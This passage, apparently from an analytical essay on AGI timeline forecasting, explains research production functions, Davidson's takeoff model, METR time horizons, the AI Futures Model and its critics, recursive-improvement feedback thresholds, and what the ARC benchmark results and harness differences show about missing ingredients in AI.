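- λ determines how much extra input helps. At 1, twice the input produces discoveries twice as fast. Below 1, some of the extra effort duplicates other work.
- β determines how quickly ideas get harder to find. At 0, a constant research effort raises *A* by the same percentage every year. Above 0, each further percentage gain takes more effort than the last.

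Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of software efficiency, *g*_A = *θ* · *A*^(−β) · *R*^λ. For this rate to stay steady, growing research input must exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. That requires λ · *g*_R = β · *g*_A, where *g*_R is the growth rate of research input, so

*g*_A = (λ/β) · *g*_R.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that software efficiency and research input have both roughly tripled each year, which makes λ/β about 1. Suppose for simplicity that λ and β are each 1. If research input keeps tripling every year, software efficiency does too, and after ten years it is about 59,000 times as high. If companies instead hold research input at its starting level, efficiency rises by the same absolute amount each year and is only about 12 times as high after ten years.

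A one-off increase in research input also gives a company only a limited lead. If the company permanently doubles its input and then resumes the old growth rate, its software eventually becomes twice as efficient as it would have been. If efficiency triples every year, that is a lead of less than eight months.

Large and small ideas all add to *A*, so the formula does not represent a breakthrough as a separate event. Forecasters estimate the constants from the total.

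### Researchers need computers

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, so they can't make much progress without chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 for final training runs, and the rest for experiments. A common way to combine the two inputs is

*R* = [*a* · *L*^ρ + (1 − *a*) · *E*^ρ]^(1/ρ),

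where *L* is research labour, *E* is compute for experiments, *a* is the weight on labour and ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. The table starts with one unit of each, gives them equal weight and increases only the labour.

| Research labour | Research input if ρ is close to 0 | Research input if ρ is −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 2.0 |

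In the last column, labour and compute are poor substitutes, and a million times as many researchers can only double the research input because they are all waiting for the same chips. This limit would hardly matter while companies hired people and bought chips at similar rates, but it matters a great deal if they can suddenly run a million AI researchers.

Nobody knows which column is closer to the truth. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a 2025 attempt to estimate how easily labour and compute substitute for each other, based on changes in wages and computing prices, was inconclusive. They suggest that companies could measure this by giving teams random amounts of labour and compute, or more cheaply by asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute or both. Past data could also exaggerate the compute bottleneck, since a company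 with abundant AI labour might choose research that needs fewer large experiments.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) combines a model of research as production with Cotra's estimates of how much compute AGI would need. It defines AGI as AI that can readily perform almost all cognitive tasks, where "readily" means that organisations could profitably put the AI to work within a year if they made it a priority. The report weights each task by how much people earned from doing it in 2020, so AI that can perform 20% of tasks can do the work that earned a fifth of that pay. The AI automates those tasks once there are also enough chips to replace everyone doing them.

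His forecast depends heavily on the effective FLOP gap, which is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can perform all cognitive tasks than AI that can perform 20% of them. He borrowed Moravec's image of a rising tide slowly covering a landscape of human abilities. In this image, the gap is how far the water must rise from covering a fifth of the land to covering the highest peak.

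The evidence about the size of the gap is weak. Davidson's median estimate was that AGI would require 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 methods, and the largest training run at the time had used about 3 × 10²⁴, so the gap could be at most 12 orders of magnitude. If the easy tasks need feedback every second in training and AGI needs it once a year, the gap is at least 7.5 orders of magnitude. But companies may find it so awkward to hand over part of a job that they automate very little until AI can do nearly all of it, which would make the gap small. Davidson's best guess, according to Open Philanthropy, was four orders of magnitude.

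In one of Davidson's examples of steady growth, spending grows at a continuous rate of 30% a year, and hardware and software at 40% each. The combined rate is 110%, so crossing a gap of six orders of magnitude takes about 13 years. His preferred gap would take a little over eight years at that rate. The median in his full model is three years, because investment rises and AI speeds up research along the way.

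Automation speeds up research because people can move to the tasks that remain. If AI does a share *f* of the tasks at negligible cost and researchers divide their time among the rest, they can work up to 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. The maximum speed-up is 1.25 times when 20% of the tasks are automated, 2 times at 50% and 10 times at 90%. This simplified calculation leaves out the limit on experiments, but it shows why most of the acceleration comes after most tasks have been automated.

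It also explains the odd result that, with the requirement for AGI fixed, a smaller gap makes AGI arrive later. Useful AI then appears only shortly before AGI, so it has less time to help build AGI.

Crox's updated inputs moved the date of full automation in Davidson's model from 2040 to late 2028, partly because they lowered the compute requirement. The model's production function still relied on an uncertain estimate of that requirement, which Davidson ranked as the most important and uncertain input, ahead of the gap.

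Epoch AI's GATE model also starts from a compute requirement and lets automation speed up AI research. It focuses more on the wider economy, where automation raises output and some of that output pays for more chips. With its median settings, GATE predicts AGI in 2034.

### How METR measures a time horizon

By 2025, METR had begun to measure the length of tasks that AI systems could complete. Forecasters could set the threshold by extending the trend in those measurements instead of guessing how much compute matches a brain.

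METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to do them. It then has an AI system attempt each task several times, and fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*s*),

where *P* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *s* is the steepness of the curve and *h* is the time horizon. If *h* is four hours and *s* is 1, the system succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. The 50% horizon is then four hours and the 80% horizon is one. Neither figure is how long the AI works, since it may finish a four-hour task in minutes.

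In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated 50% horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. A correction in March cut recent values by up to 20%. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR reported only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, and in its May 2026 update it called measurements above that length unreliable with its existing tasks. To estimate a horizon, METR needs tasks shorter than the horizon and longer ones that the system often fails. It has few of these longer tasks, so one or two results can change the estimate substantially. Adding more is expensive because METR must pay skilled people to spend days or weeks on each.

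Other problems affect shorter horizons too. The people who did the long tasks tended to be more skilled than those who did the short ones. Because METR fits a single smooth curve, a system that gets better at some tasks can also receive a lower horizon. For example, extra successes on short tasks can make the curve steeper, so that it crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

### The AI Futures Model

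Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, a forecaster, work at the AI Futures Project, a research group. In April 2025, they and their co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research, and supported it with a forecasting model. In December, they replaced that model with the AI Futures Model.

The new model forecasts when AI will be able to replace an AI company's entire coding staff, a milestone it calls an automated coder. The model converts the time horizon that users think this requires into a requirement for effective compute, then simulates when a leading company will reach it. Companies increase their effective compute by buying more compute and improving their software. The model calculates software improvement using a production function with human labour, AI labour and experiments as inputs.

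Better coding makes it faster to set up experiments, but running them still requires chips. So the model also includes research taste, the ability to choose promising directions, pick experiments and learn from the results. Lifland originally estimated that a top researcher gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median one, and later raised the estimate to 4. Improvements in taste can therefore speed up research even when compute for experiments is scarce. Once AI reaches the automated coder stage, the model simulates how long AI takes to match the best researchers' taste, and then how quickly AI improves once people are no longer needed.

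Better taste alone probably isn't enough to cause a runaway acceleration. In the December model's median case, with Lifland's settings, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last if only taste improved. But in 38% of simulations, each doubling took less time than the last.

The forecast date depends heavily on the horizon required. Kokotajlo was unsure whether an automated coder would need an 80% horizon of one month or 100 years. Going from one to the other takes about ten doublings, since 100 years is 1,200 months. That would take 3.4 years if the horizon doubled every four months, or six years if it doubled every seven months, as METR's longer trend suggests.

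The forecast also depends on the shape of the trend. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect it to be superexponential, with each doubling easier than the last. They reason that AI which outperforms people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which an exponential trend never reaches. If the next doubling takes four months and each one after that takes 10% less time, all the remaining doublings fit into 40 months, since 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40. When Kokotajlo switched his own settings to an exponential trend, the predicted date for the automated coder moved five years later, to 2034. Using the faster trend of recent years brought it back to 2030.

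### Medians, adjustments and updates

Neither forecaster simply adopted the model's output. The table gives the year by which each thought the milestone had a 50% chance of being reached. The last row is for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| December 2025 and January 2026 | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder, model output | 2029 | Late 2030 |
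| Automated coder, after adjustment | 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| AGI, after adjustment | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland moved the date for the automated coder later because the model might contain unknown mistakes and does not treat data as a separate bottleneck. He moved the date for AGI earlier because, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the model leaves out the automation of chip research and of the wider economy, which he thought would speed up the later stages. The adjustments are reasonable, but they rest on judgement, and at 18 months each they are large for a forecast of a few years.

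The two forecasters' dates have also moved in both directions. Kokotajlo's median for AGI fell from 2050 in early 2020 to 2027 by the end of 2022, and Lifland's fell from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025. Both medians then moved later. In their scenario, 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, but neither forecaster was confident of it, and Lifland's median was already 2031 when they published the scenario. Some newspapers still reported the later dates as the failure of a prediction that AGI would arrive in 2027.

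In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Brendan Halstead estimated that the horizon had recently been doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. By August they no longer wanted to rely mainly on the horizon, because it was unclear how long a horizon an automated coder required and people strongly disagreed about how superexponential the trend would be. They added two other ways to set the threshold, one based on AI company revenue and the other on coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it.

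The uplift method also has a simple version that fits in one line. If *U* is today's uplift, *U** is the uplift expected from an automated coder and *D* is the doubling time of *U* − 1, the wait is

*D* × log₂[(*U** − 1)/(*U* − 1)].

Kokotajlo's median guesses were an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months. This gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive around May 2028. If today's uplift is only 1.04, which he considered close to a lower bound, the wait rises to 44 months. Today's uplift is still disputed. A METR study had found 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought its method biased the result downwards. Programmers surveyed at Anthropic reported about 4, but people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

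All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him slightly more confident. I give this agreement less weight, since he chose the settings for each method and all three share the same projections of compute and staff. The group's overall forecasts became slightly earlier in August. These forecasts are conditional on developers going as fast as technology allows, so they do not account for governments or companies deciding to slow down.

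The forecasters also checked *AI 2027* against events and estimated that progress had been about 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. This comparison usefully tests the near-term claims, but not yet the dates for AGI. In December, Kokotajlo had thought progress would more likely than not slow within a year or two. Epoch's index showed no slowdown up to June 2026.

A reader pointed out in August that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates for AGI had not converged, even though Kokotajlo's median was then less than two and a half years away. Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning. The two forecasters use the same model and largely the same evidence, so most of their disagreement must come from settings that the evidence does not determine.

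### titotal's critique

In 2025 a pseudonymous critic called titotal made a similar point about the earlier *AI 2027* model, arguing that it had very little empirical support and that the data fit several curves that imply very different futures. The objection to the superexponential curve was especially serious because, in the 40-month example above, the horizon becomes infinite on the same date whether it starts at one hour or one second. A model with this property can forecast superhuman coding soon almost regardless of how capable AI is today.

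Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that many important factors have no good data yet, and that leaving them out would also be a choice. They had given the superexponential curve a 45% chance rather than assuming it. Even without that curve, they put the chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 above 10%. They admitted that a graph they had promoted did not show a typical run of the model, corrected some other mistakes and paid titotal $500 for finding them. They still thought their model was the least bad one available.

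That may well be true, but the least bad model can still be poor evidence. One reader of the exchange wrote that if forecasters choose a sensitive function and then pick settings that feel right, they might as well draw the graph by hand. Lifland said he had tried not to fit the settings to his beliefs, but had probably done so to some extent. He added that the modelling had changed his and Kokotajlo's minds, which a hand-drawn graph would not have done.

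The December model supports both sides. With Lifland's settings, it moved the date for a superhuman coder, a milestone close to the automated coder, from January 2027 to December 2031. The forecasters broke down the five-year delay as follows:

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller effect of AI on research before the milestone | 2 years |
| New estimates for settings, mostly about the horizon trend | 1 year |
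| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Including compute for experiments | 1 year |

Part of the two-year delay came from correcting an oversight in the old model, which assumed that if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast forever. That amounts to setting β to 0, so that ideas never get harder to find. Most of the five years came from changes to the model rather than new evidence about AI. The forecasters could find the error because they had written down their assumptions, but it had already affected anyone who relied on the first date.

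Another objection is that METR measures the horizon on tasks that usually have clear instructions and an automatic test of success, while much of a researcher's job has neither. Horizons for writing or graphic design might grow at quite different rates. An AI that can do a year-long programming task might therefore still be unable to run a research project.

### One rate for unequal discoveries

A production function assumes that a given amount of research input yields a fairly predictable amount of progress. This is plausible if progress consists of thousands of small improvements, because good and bad luck will average out, but less plausible if one idea can matter more than all the others combined.

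Gundlach and colleagues' figures imply that software efficiency grew 2.1-fold a year between 2012 and 2023, but only 1.2-fold without the switch to transformers. A forecaster who extends the higher rate assumes that researchers will find a comparable improvement every decade or so, or that the transformer's advantage will keep growing as budgets grow.

A reader of titotal's exchange took the opposite view, which is close to McCarthy's, and put a number on it. If AGI needs theoretical insights that nobody has, the reader argued, no trend can predict when it will arrive, and the best we can do is assume a constant chance per year. With an average wait of ten years, the chance of success within three years is 1 − e^(−0.3), or about 26%. If those three years pass without success, the chance for the next three is again 26%, however much computing power companies have bought in the meantime.

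Kokotajlo accepts that present AI systems may be missing something, most plausibly the ability to learn continuously from experience or to learn efficiently from little data. But he thinks much larger versions of these systems, trained on longer and more varied tasks, might automate most AI research even without those abilities. The automated researchers would soon find the missing ideas.

His argument works only if AI that is good at ordinary research can also make the unusual discoveries. Cunningham and colleagues describe how it could fail. AI may be much better at problems with a quick automatic check, such as making code run faster, than at designing a new kind of network. Suppose training has two necessary parts that each use half of the compute. Even if AI reduced the compute for one part to zero, the total would only halve, and further progress would depend entirely on the other part.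 AI could then cause a burst of rapid progress that soon stops. Some improvements also have a low limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can be made at most twice as fast.

But AI systems working on narrow problems might happen to find a general method, such as one that lets models learn efficiently after deployment. The production function cannot show whether they will, because it does not distinguish large ideas from small ones.

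### Is the feedback loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI would cause a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps getting faster even with no growth in compute or human labour. The feedback has three steps: more research input makes software more efficient, more efficient software makes AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research input. The acceleration sustains itself if the strengths of the three steps multiply to more than 1.

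For the first step they use a strength of 1, the λ/β calculated earlier. For the second, they use Epoch's Capabilities Index, which rises by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of effective compute. Tripling software efficiency thus adds about seven points. If *x* is the proportional gain in research input from each additional point, the condition is

1 × 6.5 × *x* > 1,

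so each point must add about 15% to research input. Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7. The acceleration would sustain itself if replacing one with the other made Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual gain, the researchers compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 points lower. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, there was no convincing evidence that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic staff in an internal survey reported a fourfold speed-up. That is a factor of 4^(1/16) per point, or about 9%. This is below the threshold, and the actual gain is probably smaller, because the fourfold figure is probably too high and labour is only one part of research input.

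A loop below the threshold could still make progress considerably faster, though progress would continue to depend on people, chips and money. By these figures, the loop's strength is about 0.56, so each round of feedback adds 56% as much progress as the one before, measured on a logarithmic scale. The rounds add up to 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3 times the original gain.

The result depends on how fast software has been improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, which includes all parts of development, that software improves tenfold a year. That rate would raise the strength of the first step to 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7% per point, which the 9% estimate exceeds. But tenfold growth, combined with a four- to fivefold yearly increase in training compute, should have raised Epoch's index by about 25 points a year, and the index has risen by about 15. Threefold growth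 would have raised it by 16 to 18 points a year, so the original threshold looks more consistent with the data.

The 9% is also an average over a period when AI was becoming more useful, so the latest value could be higher. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for coding by its own models grew 100-fold in the first half of 2026. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's co-authors call the calibration "very loose" and write that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They hope AI companies will release more data, including their spending on each research input.

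A loop above the threshold does not necessarily produce an intelligence explosion in the strict mathematical sense, where capabilities become infinite in a finite time. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that this also requires the generation time, the time taken by one pass around the loop, to shrink rapidly towards zero. If training and testing each new system takes at least a month, there can be at most 12 generations in a year. Each might improve on the last by a larger factor than before, making growth faster than exponential, but capabilities would still be finite after 12 finite improvements. The AI Futures forecasters made a related correction in August 2026. Their earlier model let AI benefit from better algorithms without allowing time to train a new system with them. Including that time made the fastest takeoffs less likely.

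## The ARC tests and the missing-ingredient view

A production function treats all progress as one quantity, so it cannot show whether AI lacks something that more chips and researchers would not supply. François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, designed a test that might show this. His Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), released in 2019, is a set of puzzles that most people find manageable. For five years language models barely improved on them while getting much better at most other things. People who doubted that scaling would lead to AGI often cited ARC as evidence. Between December 2024 and November 2026, AI systems came close to a perfect score on three successive versions.

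### Intelligence as efficient learning

In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can buy skill with enough training data or write it into the program. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. A simplified version of his formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of (skill reached × difficulty of generalisation) / (prior knowledge + experience).

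Generalisation difficulty is how much a task differs from anything the system has met before. If two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a new game, one after 100 matches and the other after a million, the first is far more intelligent by this definition.

Each ARC puzzle gives the solver a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Here is a small invented puzzle in the same style, with 0 for an empty cell, 3 for green and 4 for yellow:

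```
Example 1                Example 2
3 3 3 0      3 3 3 0     0 3 3 3      0 3 3 3
3 0 3 0  ->  3 4 3 0     0 3 0 0  ->  0 3 0 0
3 3 3 0      3 3 3 0     0 3 3 3      0 3 3 3
```

The rule is to colour any empty cell that green cells enclose. The second example rules out the simpler idea of colouring the middle of every shape, because its shape is open on one side. To solve these puzzles, a person needs only basic notions such as objects, counting, and inside and outside. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old puzzles doesn't help much.

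The score is just the percentage of puzzles solved. Chollet tried to hold the denominator of his formula steady by giving few examples and relying on knowledge that everyone has. This works only if nobody trains a system on huge numbers of similar puzzles, because the score would rise without accounting for the extra experience.

### Three versions in seven years

The first public contest, in 2020, offered $20,000 in prizes, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the second version of the test. GPT-3 scored 0% that year, and GPT-4o scored about 5% four years later. In a study at New York University, people solved an average of 64% of one set of the puzzles.

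In 2024 Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop started ARC Prize, a contest with more than $1 million in prizes and a target score of 85%. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reported that the best score on the private puzzles rose that year from 33% to 55.5%. The leading entrants used neural networks to guide a search for a short program that solved the puzzle, or briefly trained their model on each puzzle's examples before it answered.

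OpenAI passed the target the same month with a preview of o3, the successor to its first reasoning model. The preview scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with about 170 times as much computing. The run that scored 75.7% cost $27 a puzzle, compared with about $5 to pay a person, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that combine several rules. At least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reported that the version of o3 released to the public scored under 3% on ARC-AGI-2 and did much worse than the preview on the original test. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that by the end of 2025 the contest's winner had reached 24% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% at $2.20 a puzzle. It also reports that a company called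 Poetiq had reached 54%, at $30 a puzzle, by having Google's Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly test and revise its answers. ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 92.5% for GPT-5.6 in July 2026.

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers' report on the previous contest, had predicted that success would require new AI capabilities, including exploration, memory and the ability to acquire goals.

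In tests with about 500 members of the public, people could solve every game. The score depends on how many actions a player takes at each level compared with the median person who completed it. It falls with the square of that ratio, so a system that takes twice as many actions earns a quarter of the marks, and one that takes ten times as many earns 1%. The best model at launch scored 0.5% (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). Under this formula, a model that completes some levels slowly can still score near zero.

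### Two ways to run the same test

ARC-AGI-3 scores also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and controls what the model can remember. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%, and OpenAI looked into why. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the message history passed 175,000 characters.

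OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the model's reasoning, and summarising old messages instead of deleting them, raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% while producing a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48%. ARC Prize defended its uniform setup as the fairest way to compare companies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

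When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, the ARC organisers published two results. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, where a model carries forward only the notes it writes, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves hidden reasoning and summarises long histories. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared the 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, though Sol had used the Standard harness. On that harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain for two months.

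| Test | Launch | Results for people | Early AI score | Later AI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 64% on average on one set | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 98.5% (several models, 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | At least two people solved each puzzle | Under 3% (o3, April 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2, November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | March 2026 | People can solve every game | 0.5% (best at launch) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
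| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter harness | March 2026 | People can solve every game | None | 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

In November 2026, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100% on ARC-AGI-3 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1%. The list omits the harness used, but its 99.95% score for GPT-6 matches the Provider Adapter result, so these scores are probably not comparable with the 62.7%.

### What the rising scores are evidence of

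Larger models alone did not produce the first big rise in ARC scores. Training compute grew enormously between GPT-3 and GPT-4o, but the score rose by only five points. ARC Prize concluded from o3's results that no amount of extra compute would have let GPT-4 match them, and that further progress was "about new ideas". Nobody had run that experiment, but the record up to 2024 supports this reading. The new idea was reasoning training, which also benefited from scale, since o3 did better when it could compute for longer. Forecasters would have been badly wrong if they had extrapolated the ARC scores of 2020 to 2024 or expected the missing idea to take decades.

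Developers' efforts on this particular test explain some of the gains. OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on about three quarters of the public training puzzles, which may be one reason it outscored the released version. In late 2025 ARC Prize noticed that a Gemini model used ARC's own numbering of the colours in its reasoning, though nobody had told it which test it was taking. Its training data evidently included a lot of ARC material. Such training doesn't give a model the answers to private puzzles, but it does give it experience with ARC that the score doesn't account for.

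Smaller models show the same pattern. In November 2026, Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. A version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.8%. If a high score on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles reflected a general ability to pick up new rules, these models should have done better on the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3. Their harness may have held them back, though GPT-6 Astra scored far higher with the Standard harness.

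Memory accounts for another part. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none, well above its best result in the Standard harness. SnipVote's *Nvidia just showed that the harness, not the AI model* (2026), an automated digest of a news report, reports that Nvidia researchers raised Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100% with a custom harness that managed its memory. The digest is weak evidence, but together with OpenAI's experiment it suggests that some of the early failures came from deleted notes rather than an inability to learn.

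People who cited ARC as a test for the missing ingredient must now accept either that the leading models have that ingredient or that the low scores of 2019 to 2024 were never good evidence that anything was missing. Their best response is to treat ARC as a test of something necessary but not sufficient for AGI, which is roughly how its organisers describe it.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently, and describes the ARC-AGI series as a measure of the remaining gap. The organisers called Astra a step change but not AGI, and had warned at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. The organisers also reported that they had been wrong to expect AI to need many more actions than people even when it won. With the Provider Adapter, Astra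 used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. They are now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI that improves itself.

Sarma and colleagues note that leading AI tests often become too easy within two years. The first ARC test lasted five years, the second about 16 months and the third less than six. These shrinking intervals are a reason to doubt that AI systems' failure on the next version would reveal a lasting limit.

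### Who thinks what is missing

Continual learning is the most commonly proposed missing ingredient. Sutton, whose 2019 essay praised methods that make use of more computation, argued on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in September 2025 that language models are the wrong method of this kind. He said they learn to predict what a person would say, not what will happen in the world. He also said they have no goal of their own, so nothing that happens after they answer can count as success or failure. He wants a system that keeps learning from the consequences of its actions, with no separate training phase.

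A month later, on the same podcast, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy said AGI was about a decade away. He said that models lack, among other things, anything like the process that turns people's daily experience into lasting knowledge, perhaps during sleep. That process is similar to the cumulative learning on Russell's list.

The ARC-AGI-3 results weaken this objection for short tasks, since good notes and summaries were enough for Astra to learn a game. They are much weaker evidence about a job that takes years to master, where the notes might grow too long to use or leave out skills that are hard to put into words.

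Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI founder, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, stressed the amount of data that models need. In November 2025 he told Patel that models generalise dramatically worse than people. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. He compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, but has a worse career than a student who practises for 100 hours. He thought that making the same systems 100 times larger would not transform them, and expected a machine that learns as well as a person to arrive in five to 20 years.

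A critic writing online in late 2025 tried to quantify how much more slowly AI learns than people do. DeepMind's AlphaStar program first learned to play the video game StarCraft II by imitating a large collection of human matches. It then needed the equivalent of 60,000 years of practice against itself to reach the top league. Even a professional who had played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have had only 23 years of practice, so the program learned about 2,600 times more slowly.

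The 60,000 years do not include the human games, so the real gap may be larger. But AlphaStar had trained only on StarCraft, so the comparison is weak evidence about how fast a system with broad general knowledge can learn something new. It is more useful to consider separately how efficiently a system acquires general knowledge and how efficiently it uses that knowledge to learn one new task. Language models are still extremely inefficient at acquiring general knowledge, but Astra already learns small games with fixed rules more efficiently than most people. Sutskever's argument now depends on whether that efficiency extends to driving or running a business, which ARC does not test.

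LeCun thinks the missing part is a world model, an internal simulation that predicts the results of an action. In March 2025 he said on the *Big Technology* podcast that just scaling up language models would not produce human-level AI. He estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data, roughly as much as all the text in a large training run. Most visual detail, such as the exact movement of leaves, is unpredictable, so a system that tries to predict every pixel wastes computation. His alternative turns each scene into a more abstract description and predicts only the next description. A planner could then compare possible actions by their predicted results. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company developing this approach.

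According to ARC Prize, Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact models of their objects and rules, and used those models to plan. Nobody had given it a separate world-model component. LeCun could fairly reply that a small grid with fixed rules contains none of the irrelevant detail that makes the physical world hard to predict.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, thinks neural networks need symbolic structure, meaning explicit variables and rules that apply to every case. In June 2025 he drew attention to an Apple study that tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs one at a time. A stack of *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so eight discs take 255, but the procedure is always the same. The models solved small stacks but failed almost completely on larger ones. In a September 2025 essay for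 the *New York Times*, Marcus again argued for combining neural networks with symbolic methods and built-in knowledge of the world.

Critics of the Apple study pointed out that a model can often write a short program that solves the puzzle for any number of discs. Marcus says such cases support his view, because the program supplies the symbols. Similarly, Astra invented an algebraic shorthand for the ARC games, and it wrote its own maze solvers and planners when ARC Prize let it run code. In mid-2026, ARC Prize awarded its first ARC-AGI-3 milestone prize to a small language model that plays by writing Python. Marcus may be right that hard problems call for symbols, but Astra's developers did not have to build the shorthand in, so this ingredient need not involve a new design.

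Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has named several gaps in current AI, including continual learning and world models. The most demanding is the ability to form original concepts. In a July 2025 interview with Lex Fridman, he suggested training a model only on what people knew in 1900 and seeing whether it discovers relativity. At Davos in January 2026, he said that finding the right question or theory is much harder than solving a problem someone else has stated. He has said that AGI may take one or two more breakthroughs, but he still gave a 50% chance of reaching it by the end of the decade.

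### Can anyone be confident of a near date?

The critic who calculated AlphaStar's learning speed put the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at well under one in 1,000. By Christiano's argument, an estimate that low requires near certainty that existing methods will fail and that nobody will find the missing idea in time. The evidence for either is much too weak to justify that certainty. One of the critic's main reasons was that no language model had produced a correct and novel idea in any academic field, which was no longer true by the end of 2026.

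A more careful argument online in 2025 was about whether *confident* short timelines make sense. One participant thought AGI might well arrive before about 2030, but would otherwise need several more ideas and take far longer. The other agreed that each year without AGI should lower its estimated likelihood, but saw no reason for a sharp drop, because money and chips can take longer than expected to reach the right projects, and a new idea may need many smaller ones before it works.

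To justify the sharp drop, a forecaster must know roughly when existing methods would succeed, as well as whether they would. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50% chance that existing methods suffice, in which case AGI is equally likely to arrive in each of the five years from 2027 to 2031. Otherwise, it has a 2% chance of arriving each year. The yearly chance, if AGI hasn't already arrived, is then 11% in 2027, about 19% in 2031 and 2% in 2032. If existing methods were instead equally likely to succeed in any of the 15 years from 2027, the yearly chance would be about 4% in 2027 and 5% in 2032.

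They also disagreed about one possible missing ingredient, a system that generates realistic three-dimensional scenes. The first participant thought such a system, combined with a search method designed by people, might be one of the last pieces. AlphaGo had worked in a similar way, and it took DeepMind about four more years to build MuZero, which mastered Go without being given the rules. The second participant compared the proposal to the hand-written filters of early computer vision. People can imagine scenes because of a more general ability to notice something odd, investigate it and form a better idea of what is going on. If that ability is the missing ingredient, adding a scene generator would reproduce one of its results but not the ability itself.

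### Three replies

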